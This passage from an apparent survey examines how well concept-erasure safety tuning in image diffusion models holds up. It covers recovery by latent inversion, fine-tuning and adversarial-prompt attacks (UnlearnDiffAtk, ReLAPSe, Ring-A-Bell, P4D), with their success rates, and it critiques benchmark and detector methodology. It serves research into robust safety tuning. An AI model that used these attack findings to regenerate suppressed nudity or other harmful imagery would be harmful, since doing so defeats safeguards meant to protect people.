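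The plausibility of the noise has a simple formula. In normal use, the program draws each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The negative log-likelihood of a starting noise $z$ is then

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert_2^2, \qquad D = 16{,}384$$

For ordinary noise, this value is about 23,250, plus or minus 90. A lower value isn't always better. A latent of all zeros has the lowest possible value, about 15,000, but the model produces poor images from it because its training included no such inputs.

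Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how far the values for pictures of the erased concept lay from those of ordinary noise, and divided this by the same distance for unrelated photographs. A ratio near 1 means the noise behind the erased concept is about as plausible as the noise behind other pictures. Successful erasure should give a high ratio. For churches, the ratio was 2.00 after ESD, compared with 2.06 for the unmodified model.

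All the results include this comparison with the unmodified model. For churches, the unmodified model and two of the tuned models had the same PSNR, 28.71. For tench, a kind of fish, the unmodified model and every tuned model scored 31.41. Either erasure removed almost none of the models' information about these concepts, or the probe's results hardly depend on that information.

To check this second possibility, the researchers cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and ran the same test on the result, which no model should have learned to draw. Reconstruction was much worse, with a PSNR of 15 decibels compared with 26.3 for the intact picture, and the noise was less plausible, at 23,890 compared with 23,050. So inversion doesn't work equally well on every picture. But a shuffled picture is unlike any natural picture, so the test shows only that the model handles natural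 pictures better than scrambled ones, not that it needs to know about churches in particular.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for at least ten different starting noises that would produce each of five pictures per concept. They found them for every method, usually with some loss of image quality (about 23 decibels for churches). If these results reflect real knowledge in the model, a developer couldn't remove a picture by blocking one starting noise.

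### A network that has learned nothing

The most damaging evidence against inversion as a test comes from *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which itself used inversion. To test tuned models without any text, the researchers inverted pictures with an empty prompt. They then tried the same procedure on an untrained U-Net with random weights. Standard inversion still produced images that a classifier identified as Van Gogh's style in 48 per cent of cases. For a celebrity's face, a detector named the right person in 86 per cent. Their earlier method, which inverted more accurately by correcting small errors along the way, did even worse as a test, with 60 and 88 per cent.

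This is possible because the starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so inversion can store the picture in the noise. A network then only has to preserve that information. A close reconstruction therefore does not by itself show what the network has learned.

Xiang and colleagues found a sign that separates these false successes from normal generation. As training noise gradually replaces a picture, the sum of the squared numbers in the latent, which they call its energy, should change in a predictable way:

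$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t \rVert_2^2 = a_t \lVert z_0 \rVert_2^2 + (1 - a_t)\,D$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent of the clean picture, and $a_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The expected energy moves from the picture's value to that of pure noise, 16,384. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, inversion followed this curve reasonably well. On the random network, the energy collapsed and even moved in the opposite direction.

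The new version has two safeguards. Inversion starts from a picture with some noise mixed in, because the first steps are numerically fragile, and the method penalises latents whose energy falls far below the expected value. The repeated test on the random network used 50 pictures of each kind and compared the results with the targets using LPIPS, DreamSim (a distance trained to match human judgements of similarity) and DINOv2 (a similarity between image features). On the random network, the desired result is high distances, low similarity and a low recognition rate.

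| Version, run on the random network | LPIPS (Van Gogh / face) | DreamSim (Van Gogh / face) | DINOv2 similarity (Van Gogh / face) | Recognised, % (Van Gogh / face) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 0.396 / 0.286 | 0.212 / 0.164 | 0.725 / 0.695 | 48 / 86 |
| Earlier method | 0.361 / 0.245 | 0.181 / 0.140 | 0.769 / 0.730 | 60 / 88 |
| With the new starting point only | 0.482 / 0.484 | 0.270 / 0.256 | 0.633 / 0.588 | 28 / 60 |
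| With both safeguards | 0.651 / 0.749 | 0.493 / 0.625 | 0.434 / 0.400 | 0 / 0 |

The false successes disappeared, but most of the successes on tuned models remained. Across eight erasure methods, the version with both safeguards recovered churches in an average of 89.5 per cent of attempts, tench in 75.0 per cent and Van Gogh's style in 66.8 per cent. The result also held for PixArt, a transformer. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from it, ordinary prompts produced none, but inversion recovered 42 out of 50.

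These findings rule out the crudest explanation, that any network would pass the test, but they don't fully establish that the tuned models retain what they learned about churches. The researchers designed the energy penalty around the failure of the random network, so the design partly guarantees that network's score of zero. An untrained network also lacks far more than knowledge of churches. A model trained on millions of photographs, none of them showing a church, would still have learned to draw stone, windows and sky, and might rebuild a church from noise that already encodes one. Testing such a model would separate general drawing ability from knowledge of the concept, as the digit experiment did on a small scale for fitted vectors.

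Xiang and colleagues inverted pictures of four erased objects into starting noise and recorded the activity inside the tuned networks. The noise showed little grouping by object, but the internal activity formed distinct clusters. These clusters are consistent with retained concepts, but a network that merely distinguishes shapes and textures might also produce them, since each set of noise came from pictures of a different object.

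The control also weakens the earlier reconstruction results, though not completely. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a different inversion method, with captions, and did not check an untrained network. Their likelihood formula depends on the same energy, so it can detect a collapse in a single picture. For the intact church, the value of 23,050 corresponds to an energy of about 16,000, only 2 or 3 per cent below normal. Their headline ratio offers less protection because it divides one distance by another, so it could stay near 1 even if inversion went wrong equally for churches and everything else.

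### Bringing a concept back by further training

Another test for remaining knowledge is how easily further training restores it. This changes the weights, so it isn't recovery in the sense used here, but it can show how thoroughly the safety tuning removed the knowledge.

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) lightly fine-tuned models from which ESD or UCE had erased an object. They did this in two ways. One reverses ESD's training direction. The other, DreamBooth, is commonly used to teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. A classifier recognised the ten objects in 74.9 per cent of the unmodified model's pictures. ESD reduced this to 0.5 per cent, after which reversed training raised it to 76.7 per cent and DreamBooth to 47.0 per cent. UCE reduced it to 11.2 per cent, after which reversed training raised it to 48.8 per cent and DreamBooth to 58.3 per cent. Restoring one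 object, a cassette player, took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Fast restoration suggests that the tuned model retained much of its original ability. But DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they don't know, and Liu and Zhang did not compare the tuned model with one that had never learned the objects. Their description also leaves unclear whether the signal for reversed training came from the tuned model or the unmodified one. If it came from the unmodified one, the procedure would teach the concept afresh. Their results show that these erasures can be reversed quickly, which matters a great deal to anyone who publishes weights, but they are weaker evidence about what the weights contained before the restoration.

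Fine-tuning on unrelated material avoids most of this difficulty, because the new pictures don't show the suppressed concept. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user or company adapts a safety-tuned model to a new style or subject without intending to undo its safety. Suppression often broke down. Models tuned with ESD, RECE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, produced safe pictures before the adaptation and harmful ones after it. The pictures stayed coherent and of high quality, so an operator might not notice the change. The same kind of failure appeared in newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

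How the operator adapts the model makes a difference. For most of the stronger safety methods, training a small LoRA preserved suppression better than updating all the weights, while methods that were weak to begin with failed either way. Alam and colleagues turn the loss into a robustness score, where $\Delta_h$ is the rise in harmful output after harmless fine-tuning:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

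If nothing changes, $\Delta_h$ is 0 and the score is 0.5, so only a model that became safer could score higher. SPQR takes the harmonic mean of this stability score and the scores for safety, prompt following and image quality, so a low value in any of them pulls the result down. A model that didn't change at all and scored 0.9 on the other three would get 0.75 overall. The scores are therefore useful for ranking methods but shouldn't be read as percentages of safety retained.

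The training pictures were harmless, so they can't have supplied the harmful content directly. Most likely, the tuned model had kept the ability, and small changes to its weights disrupted whatever was suppressing it. Recombination could also contribute, since Friedrich and colleagues found models assembling unsafe pictures from parts that were harmless in training.

### What a recovery from a prompt proves

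An adversarial prompt supplies much less information than the probes that start from a picture. It has a limited number of tokens and is used with an ordinary seed and unchanged weights. A few words can't specify the arches, towers and stonework of a particular church, so if the model draws them, most of that information must come from its weights. In that case, the concept was suppressed rather than removed, by the definition given earlier.

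This conclusion holds only if the picture shows a church and the prompt doesn't describe one piece by piece. A search guided by a classifier may find pictures that the classifier labels as churches but a person would not. A model that no longer has churches as a concept might still assemble something like one from a prompt that describes a tower, coloured glass and rows of benches. Even when both conditions are met, recovery shows only that the model can draw a church. How often prompts succeed, and whether the pictures are as good as the unmodified model's, must be measured separately.

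A failed search shows only that one procedure, with a certain amount of computation and a certain set of prompts, found nothing. In tests by Lu and colleagues, adversarial prompts restored the object in 7.2 per cent of pictures from models tuned with RECE, but fitted vectors restored it in 58.2 per cent. In some cases, both kinds of search failed to bring back a church after gradient ascent or STEREO, but adding noise with the same prompt and seed succeeded. When Xiang and colleagues tested for Van Gogh's style after STEREO, all five prompt-based attacks scored zero, while inversion reached 46 per cent. Because the starting noise can carry so much of the picture, these results together don't establish whether the style survived in the model.

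## What counts as a recovery: benchmarks, detectors and success rates

Researchers usually sum up how often prompts bring a concept back in one number, the attack success rate (ASR). *EGLOCE* (2026) defines it as the fraction of adversarial prompts that still produce the suppressed content. For $n$ test prompts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image that the safety-tuned model generates from the adversarial version of prompt $i$, and $J(x_i)$ is 1 if the detector finds the concept in it and 0 if not. If the detector finds churches in 60 of 100 images, the ASR is 60 per cent. The formula does not specify where the prompts come from, what the detector counts, or how many images the model generates for each prompt. Research teams make these choices differently, so two ASRs may not measure the same thing.

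### Prompts that fail without an attack

Some prompts produce the suppressed concept even without an attack. Suppose a model tuned not to draw churches still draws them for 20 of 100 ordinary prompts, and an attack raises this to 60, including the first 20. The ASR is 60 per cent, but the attack recovered a church for only 40 of the 80 prompts that the tuning had suppressed. In general, if a share $b$ of the prompts fail anyway, and a share $a$ fail either with or without the attack, the attack's own success rate is:

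$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 50 per cent.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates with and without an attack for Van Gogh's style. For some attacks, a prompt counts as a success if either its ordinary or its adversarial version produces the style. After erasure with ESD, the rate was 2 per cent for ordinary prompts and 32 per cent with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that needs the tuned weights. After erasure with SPM, the rates were 42 and 88 per cent. If both rates cover the same prompts, nearly half of the successes in SPM's 88 per cent needed no attack. Among the prompts that did not produce the style without an attack, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 31 per cent for ESD and 79 per cent for SPM.

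Some papers report an "attack success rate" when there is no attack. *HyperErase* (2026), for example, uses the term for plain requests to draw an object.

### Where the test prompts come from

I2P, the benchmark behind the nudity counts given earlier, comes from Schramowski and colleagues' work on safe sampling. It has 4,703 prompts, each with its own seed, and a prompt might not contain an explicit request for inappropriate content.

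The labels in I2P are unreliable. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues, human annotators relabelled the whole set. They classed 36.3 per cent of the prompts as safe or irrelevant and 35.1 per cent as copyright matters, a category that the original labels lacked. They classed only 122 prompts, or 2.6 per cent, as sexual, compared with 17.7 per cent in the original labels. But a prompt that reads as harmless can still produce nudity. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues described earlier, a detector flagged about 17 per cent of the unmodified model's images for the I2P prompts. I2P is therefore still useful, but a tuned model's rate on the full set means little without the unmodified model's rate beside it. A tuned model's rate of 10 per cent, for example, would be more than half the unmodified model's rate in that test.

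Other test sets consist of prompts produced by attacks. Ring-A-Bell derives its prompts from a text encoder's representation of a sensitive concept. P4D (Prompting4Debugging) automatically searches for prompts that get past concept erasure and safe sampling. The 2,000 attack prompts in JailbreakDiffBench come from MMA-Diffusion and include both the adversarial originals and versions with the non-dictionary words removed.

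A researcher can replay such a set of prompts on a new model or run the attack again on that model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study of success rates for language models, calls the first a transfer attack and the second a direct attack. A low success rate on replayed prompts shows only that the old prompts no longer work, which is weaker evidence of safety than a failed search for new ones.

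Prompt sets with the same name can differ in size. The percentages for Ring-A-Bell in *VisualErase* fit a set of 95 prompts, while those in *TEA* (2026) fit 79. In the UnlearnDiffAtk column of *VisualErase*, the paper's own method fails on 36 of 118 cases, but ESD's figure of 76.1 per cent fits 142 cases, not 118. Small sets also leave a wide margin of error. If an attack fails on all 50 prompts in a test, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

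Six-CD, a benchmark for concept removal, includes explicit prompts and versions of them with the explicit terms removed. The edited prompts test whether a tuned model can still draw an ordinary person. For painting styles, UnlearnCanvas's measures include how often the erased style is absent and how well the model keeps other styles and other content. For objects, many researchers use Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes that include churches, parachutes and tench.

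JailbreakDiffBench draws on several of these sources and on websites. It has 10,000 harmless prompts, the 2,000 attack prompts, and 3,750 harmful prompts that passed human review. Jin and colleagues used 400 harmful prompts to test attacks on complete systems with a prompt filter and an image filter, not on safety-tuned weights. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both filters and GPT-4o judges the image harmful. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attack called DACA got 57 per cent of its prompts past both filters, but its attack success rate was 8.25 per cent because most of the resulting images were harmless.

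These rates can't be used as estimates of success rates on tuned weights. The prompt filter caught nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's odd-looking prompts, and Ring-A-Bell's ASR never exceeded 0.75 per cent. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) found nudity in 45.7 per cent of the images generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts by a model tuned with ESD and run without filters.

### What the detectors count

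NudeNet, the most common nudity detector, detects individual body parts and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose which parts count and the minimum score. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45 and includes bare male chests. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and excludes them. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 but also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone in sandals can count as nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false positives at lower thresholds. A picture of a shirtless man with a score of 0.65 would count as a successful attack in two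 of these four papers.

Xiang and colleagues compared NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 with a stricter rule that counts only clearly recognisable explicit nudity. The stricter rule combines NudeNet's score with the answers to two questions put to LlavaGuard, a model that judges safety from images and text. For the unmodified model and ordinary prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1 per cent of cases and the stricter rule flagged 35.6 per cent. For ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk, the rates were 76.1 and 5.6 per cent. NudeNet flagged 36 cases from the researchers' own tuned model, and the stricter rule flagged none of them. NudeNet's false alarms included blurred areas, male torsos, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets.

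The stricter rule also has weaknesses. The researchers set its thresholds on a small sample of 83 hand-labelled images, where it found 15 of 19 real cases and raised no false alarms. A rule usually does better on the images used to tune it than on new ones. It also counts blurred nudity as suppressed, which favours the researchers' method because that method often produces such blur. But if the rule misses about a fifth of real cases everywhere, correcting for this only raises 35.6 per cent to about 45 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from NudeNet's false alarms and the stricter definition.

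OpenNSFW2 gives the whole image a single score instead of detecting body parts. Komaei Koma and colleagues count any image scoring above 0.5 as nudity. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, covers inappropriate content in general, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses it for the I2P categories other than nudity.

Jin and colleagues tested Q16 and other detectors on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless generated images, all checked by people. Q16 flagged 41 per cent of the harmful images and 6.4 per cent of the harmless ones. LlavaGuard flagged 45 per cent and 4.1 per cent respectively, and GPT-4o flagged 86 per cent and 2.9 per cent. The harmful images covered many categories, so the figures for nudity alone may differ.

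The effect of such errors on a success rate follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give. If $\alpha$ is the true share of images with the concept, TPR the share of these that the detector catches, and FPR the share of the other images that it wrongly flags, then the expected rate is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

With Q16's error rates, a model that never produces harmful images would score 6.4 per cent, and a model that produces them 20 per cent of the time would score about 13 per cent (0.41 × 0.2 + 0.064 × 0.8). The detector would therefore reduce a 20-point difference between the models to about 7 points.

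Detector errors are more misleading when they differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, yet their measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent. With image models, an erasure method that leaves blurred patches may trigger NudeNet more often than one that draws clothes. *TEA* suggests that FLUX's detailed, photographic skin may also make a body-part detector more likely to fire. *TEA* also applied LlavaGuard to the same images and found that LlavaGuard's detection rate on the P4D prompts fell from 20.66 to below 1 per cent after *TEA*'s tuning. This supports the paper's view that some of NudeNet's remaining detections were false, though a detector that misses many real cases would also give low rates.

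For objects, researchers commonly use ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and count an image as a recovery if the classifier's top prediction is the erased object. The classifier recognises nearly all of the unmodified model's French horns, as mentioned earlier, but only 15.6 per cent of its cassette players, according to Komaei Koma and colleagues. A recovery rate of 15 per cent would therefore be almost complete for cassette players but poor for French horns. The classifier can also respond to context. Xiang and colleagues found that it labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench, so they showed their tench results only as pictures.

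Style classifiers also need a cutoff. Xiang and colleagues count a picture as a Van Gogh only if the classifier ranks that style first among 129. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a style that appears anywhere in the top ten. If the classifier ranked the styles at random, 0.8 per cent of pictures would count as Van Goghs under the stricter rule and 7.8 per cent under the looser one.

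### One image or twenty

A tuned model may draw a church from one seed and a field from the next. If each image has a 5 per cent chance of showing a church, the chance that at least one of 20 independent images does is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The same model and prompt therefore have a success rate of 5 per cent per image, but 64 per cent if at least one success in 20 images is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can mislead in a comparison of two attacks on a language model, with reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The comparison used the best of 392 answers for the first attack and a single answer for the second. With 392 tries, even a 1 per cent chance per try gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

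A paper that reports only the average success rate per image doesn't show how many prompts succeed at least once. Suppose 100 prompts have an average rate of 5 per cent. If every prompt has a 5 per cent chance of producing a church in each image, about 64 of them will produce at least one in 20 images. If five prompts always produce a church and the other 95 never do, only five will.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested how much the seed matters, using 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD and no adversarial prompts. They generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's own seed, then 20 images per prompt with other seeds, or 4,000 per model. They also measured how often nudity appeared with 20 other seeds for the prompts that had seemed safe in the single-seed test. Five students judged another set of 2,000 images per model, from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each. The table gives the percentage of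 images with nudity. ACE and EAP are newer fine-tuning methods.

| Model | One seed, OpenNSFW2 | 20 seeds, OpenNSFW2 | Seemingly safe prompts, new seeds | 20 seeds, NudeNet | 20 seeds, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 | 17.2 | 49.7 |
| EAP | 32.5 | 28.6 | 25 | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 | 6.3 | 33.0 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 | 5.3 | 24.0 |
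| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 | 5.7 | 24.6 |

The rates for one seed and for 20 are close, so a single seed per prompt is enough to estimate the average across many prompts, but not to declare a particular prompt safe. For Forget-Me-Not, which the table omits, 55 per cent of the new images from prompts that had passed the first test contained nudity.

These are percentages of images, not prompts. With ESD, about 172 prompts passed the first test, and 7 per cent of their 3,440 new images is about 240. Those images could have come from as few as 13 prompts or from all 172. If every prompt had the same 7 per cent chance of failing on each new image, about 77 per cent of them would have failed at least once. The study doesn't report how many prompts failed, so its results show that a single-seed test misses failures but not how many prompts it wrongly passes.

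An attack that tries 20 seeds per prompt benefits from the extra seeds as well as from its altered wording. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from a language model for each unaltered request and got at least one harmful answer for 83 per cent of the requests, close to the 88 per cent reported for the best of 17 attacks. They used a different judge, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. The same test can be applied to image models, where a fair baseline gives the ordinary prompt as many seeds as the adversarial one.

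The students found more nudity than either detector did. For ESD, they found it in nearly twice as many images as OpenNSFW2 and more than four times as many as NudeNet. Komaei Koma and colleagues write that the human results closely match the automatic ones. The rankings of the methods do roughly match, but the rates do not, although the human test used fewer prompts, which may explain some of the difference. NudeNet undercounted relative to the students, who had only to say whether nudity was present. In *VisualErase*, it flagged far more images than met the stricter rule used by Xiang and colleagues, which required recognisable explicit anatomy. Whether a detector overcounts or undercounts can therefore depend on how nudity is defined.

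### Grading with a different detector

Many attacks use a detector to decide which attempts to keep. If the same detector then grades the result, its false alarms count as successes. Suppose a model can no longer draw churches, and a detector wrongly finds one in 2 per cent of its images. A search that checks 100 images per prompt has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so the detector would report recoveries for about 87 of 100 prompts. A second detector with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would confirm only about two of those 87.

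Two detectors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so adding the second may help less. In an experiment on a language model, Chouldechova and colleagues used either the final judge or a separate scorer to choose the best answer. Using the separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. But this is a weak test of independence, because the scorer and the judge had the same kind of training on data from the same source.

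The same risk exists when a detector guides the safety tuning. Komaei Koma and colleagues propose a training method in which the model generates 20 images for each update, NudeNet scores them, and training uses the four with the most nudity. They graded the tuned models with OpenNSFW2 to avoid rewarding a model for exploiting NudeNet's mistakes. For objects, they used one ImageNet classifier for guidance and another for grading.

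They also graded the models with NudeNet as a check. When they added their method to Receler, the number of images with nudity fell by 59 per cent according to NudeNet, 53 per cent according to OpenNSFW2 and 34 per cent according to people. One would expect this if the model had partly learned to produce images that pass NudeNet, the detector that guided it. With ESD, however, the reductions were 56, 61 and 89 per cent, so NudeNet showed the smallest. Grading with the guiding detector doesn't always inflate the result, but nobody can tell whether it has without another measure.

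### Hard cases

An image counts as a recovery if the suppressed concept is recognisable in it, even if the image is damaged. For example, a church with two fused towers and smeared windows is a recovery if the model was tuned not to draw churches. The defects affect only the image's quality.

Partial matches, such as the churches that only lost their crosses under ESD, are harder to classify. Whether they count depends on what the developer set out to erase, so researchers need to define a recovery before they look at the results. Xiang and colleagues do this for nudity, listing what counts and stating that underwear, bare skin alone and suggestive poses do not.

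A picture may also show the concept but ignore the rest of the request, as when the prompt asks for a church beside a lake and the model draws one on a city street. Jin and colleagues' formal definition of a successful attack requires the image to match the original request, but they report this match separately from the ASR. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, between 30 and 58 per cent of the images matched, depending on the attack.

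A picture that contains only a misleading texture or setting should not count as a recovery. For example, a classifier may label a picture of a rod, a lake and a blurred shape as a tench, even though the model hasn't drawn one. A person can usually reject such cases at a glance. In JailbreakDiffBench, human checking lowered the ASR by at most half a percentage point, or two prompts out of 400. For Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 1.5, those two prompts were the only successes, so the ASR fell to zero.

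None of these rules measures how good the recovered images are. The detector's output in the ASR formula is either 0 or 1, so a church with fused towers counts as much as a sharp, well-proportioned one. Two attacks that each recover 60 churches from 100 prompts have the same ASR, even if one set of pictures matches the unmodified model's and the other is blurred and discoloured. Some researchers set a minimum quality for success, which excludes the worst pictures but still treats all the others as equal.

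## How often altered prompts bring content back

*ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that brought back nudity for every test prompt on a model tuned with ESD, but for only 19 per cent of prompts on one tuned with EraseDiff. Success rates also vary between attacks, which require different amounts of access to the model.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole tuned model, including its weights. UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and ReLAPSe all need this access, which anyone has once a developer publishes the weights. A successful attack shows that the tuned network still draws the concept for some prompt. A failed white-box attack is stronger evidence of resistance than a failed attack with less access, because the attacker had more information.

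P4D also needs a copy of the unmodified model. UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), instead needs only an example picture of the concept. In tests on an ESD model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, example pictures from version 2.1 worked about as well as pictures from 1.4, and the attack recovered churches for 60 per cent of prompts with either. Withholding the original model therefore gives a developer little protection.

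Other attacks use only a text encoder. Kim and Qi put Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion in this group, since neither needs access to the diffusion model. When such an attack succeeds, it implies that the tuned image network still responds to the encoder's vectors much as an untuned one would. Keeping the diffusion model's weights secret is then a weak defence, because encoders such as CLIP are public. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* labels Ring-A-Bell "black-box", a term that can also describe attacks made without access to any part of the model.

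Some attackers send prompts to a hosted service and see only the images it returns. DiffZOO, from 2025, is one such attack. Success shows that an ordinary customer could generate the suppressed concept despite any filters the service applies, but it doesn't show whether the weakness is in the model's weights or elsewhere. The new-seed test by Komaei Koma and colleagues requires even less of the user, who only repeats an ordinary prompt.

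Attacks with more access to the model don't always succeed more often. One set of results that Kolton and colleagues reproduce comes from the developers of ZIUM, a 2025 attack. In these results, the success rates for nudity after ESD are 80.2 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk, 49.2 per cent for Ring-A-Bell and only 29.5 per cent for P4D, even though P4D uses far more of the model than Ring-A-Bell does. For churches, Ring-A-Bell scored 2 per cent, below the 14 per cent for ordinary prompts. A low rate may therefore mean that the attack is poor or that it suits a different concept.

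Access to the model also matters only during the search for a prompt. Anyone can type in the prompt once it is found, so one that took full access to find may work on a hosted copy of the same model.

### Recovery rates by tuning method

The nudity rates below are consistent with a set of 142 I2P prompts, the number Zhang, Jia and colleagues used. For churches, they had GPT-4 write 50 prompts and checked that the unmodified model drew a church. They kept each prompt's original seed and guidance scale, so any change in the result came from the wording.

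ReLAPSe has two versions. One fits the attack to each test prompt, and the other trains a single attack on the whole set. The table gives success rates in per cent. The attack columns include prompts that already produced the concept without an attack.

| Tuning method | Suppressed concept | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe, shared | ReLAPSe, fitted to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Nudity | 20.42 | 73.24 | 95.77 | 100 |
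| Forget-Me-Not | Nudity | 88.03 | 97.89 | 90.85 | 100 |
| SPM | Nudity | 54.93 | 91.55 | 87.32 | 100 |
| UCE | Nudity | 21.83 | 79.58 | 50.00 | 98.59 |
| AdvUnlearn | Nudity | 7.70 | 21.83 | 84.51 | 93.66 |
| ScissorHands | Nudity | 0 | 6.34 | 4.93 | 62.68 |
| SalUn | Nudity | 1.41 | 18.31 | 7.04 | 58.45 |
| EraseDiff | Nudity | 0 | 2.10 | 0 | 19.01 |
| ESD | Church | 14 | 60 | 84 | 96 |

Much of the measured success against Forget-Me-Not and SPM came from prompts that produced the content without any alteration. Among the prompts that the tuning had suppressed, UnlearnDiffAtk brought nudity back for 66 per cent with ESD, 81 per cent with SPM and 15 per cent with AdvUnlearn. The fitted version of ReLAPSe raised the AdvUnlearn figure to 93 per cent.

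Against AdvUnlearn, ReLAPSe's shared attack did nearly as well as its fitted one, so many prompts probably have a weakness in common. Against ScissorHands, the shared attack scored 4.93 per cent and the fitted one 62.68 per cent, which suggests that the weak points there depend more on the individual request.

The church results are easier to trust than those for nudity. Kolton and colleagues used the same types of detector as Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who relied on NudeNet for nudity. Few of NudeNet's detections for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk met the stricter rule described earlier, so the 100 per cent rate for ESD may include many images that a person wouldn't count as nude. The church test didn't use NudeNet, and the rate still rose from 14 to 96 per cent.

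The attacks also recovered painting styles, though less often after ESD. ReLAPSe recovered Van Gogh's style for 44 per cent of prompts, compared with 32 per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk. After UCE, ordinary prompts already recovered the style 62 per cent of the time, so the attacks could add little.

On one graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 31 minutes to find each prompt for objects, and P4D took 44. The shared version of ReLAPSe takes a long time to train but then produces prompts without a new search for each one.

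### Comparing the attacks

Kolton and colleagues ran their own attack but copied the other results from earlier papers, which don't always agree. For nudity after ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk scores 76.05 per cent in Zhang, Jia and colleagues' original paper, and 73.24 and 80.20 per cent in two tables in *ReLAPSe*. Results for P4D differ much more. Against Forget-Me-Not, P4D recovered churches for 98 per cent of prompts in its original paper and 20 per cent in the results from ZIUM's developers.

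P4D's 20 per cent is lower than the 52 per cent for ordinary prompts in the same table. That can't happen under Zhang, Jia and colleagues' definition, which adds the attack's successes to those of the ordinary prompts. The ZIUM paper must count successes differently, at least for P4D.

AdvUnlearn's rate without an attack is 7.70 per cent in one of the *ReLAPSe* tables and 21.10 per cent in another. The second table also gives 21.10 per cent for ESD without an attack and for AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk, so the repeated figure may be a copying error. With the lower starting rate, UnlearnDiffAtk, the older attack, overcame some of AdvUnlearn's suppression, but in the second table it had no effect. ReLAPSe's result hardly changes, since it succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the suppressed prompts with either starting rate.

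Kolton and colleagues also give ReLAPSe several tries per test case, sampling more than one altered prompt and counting a success if any of the resulting images shows the concept. If UnlearnDiffAtk's 2.10 per cent against EraseDiff were its chance of success in a single try, ten independent tries would succeed at least once 19 per cent of the time, about the same as ReLAPSe's rate. Real tries are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are harder than others, so this doesn't show that extra tries explain the improvement. But readers can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from a better attack and how much from the extra tries.

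Comparisons down a column are safer because the attack and the counting method stay the same. ReLAPSe isn't the strongest attack for every concept. For Van Gogh's style after ESD, ZIUM scored 86 per cent and ReLAPSe scored 44.

### Methods that resisted

EraseDiff was the most resistant method in the table. The fitted version of ReLAPSe succeeded against it on 27 of 142 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 13 and 26 per cent. The rates for SalUn and ScissorHands are far above this range, so EraseDiff's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a model that had become bad at drawing people would also pass a nudity test, so EraseDiff's ordinary images need checking too.

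SalUn and ScissorHands resisted UnlearnDiffAtk well but failed on more than half of the prompts under ReLAPSe. AdvUnlearn, which was trained against adversarial prompts, resisted some attacks but declined more steeply under others. For nudity, the attack success rate was 2.8 per cent with Ring-A-Bell and 5.6 per cent with P4D, but 91.5 per cent with ZIUM and 93.66 per cent with ReLAPSe. For churches, the rate rose from 8 per cent with UnlearnDiffAtk to 92 per cent with the fitted version of ReLAPSe.

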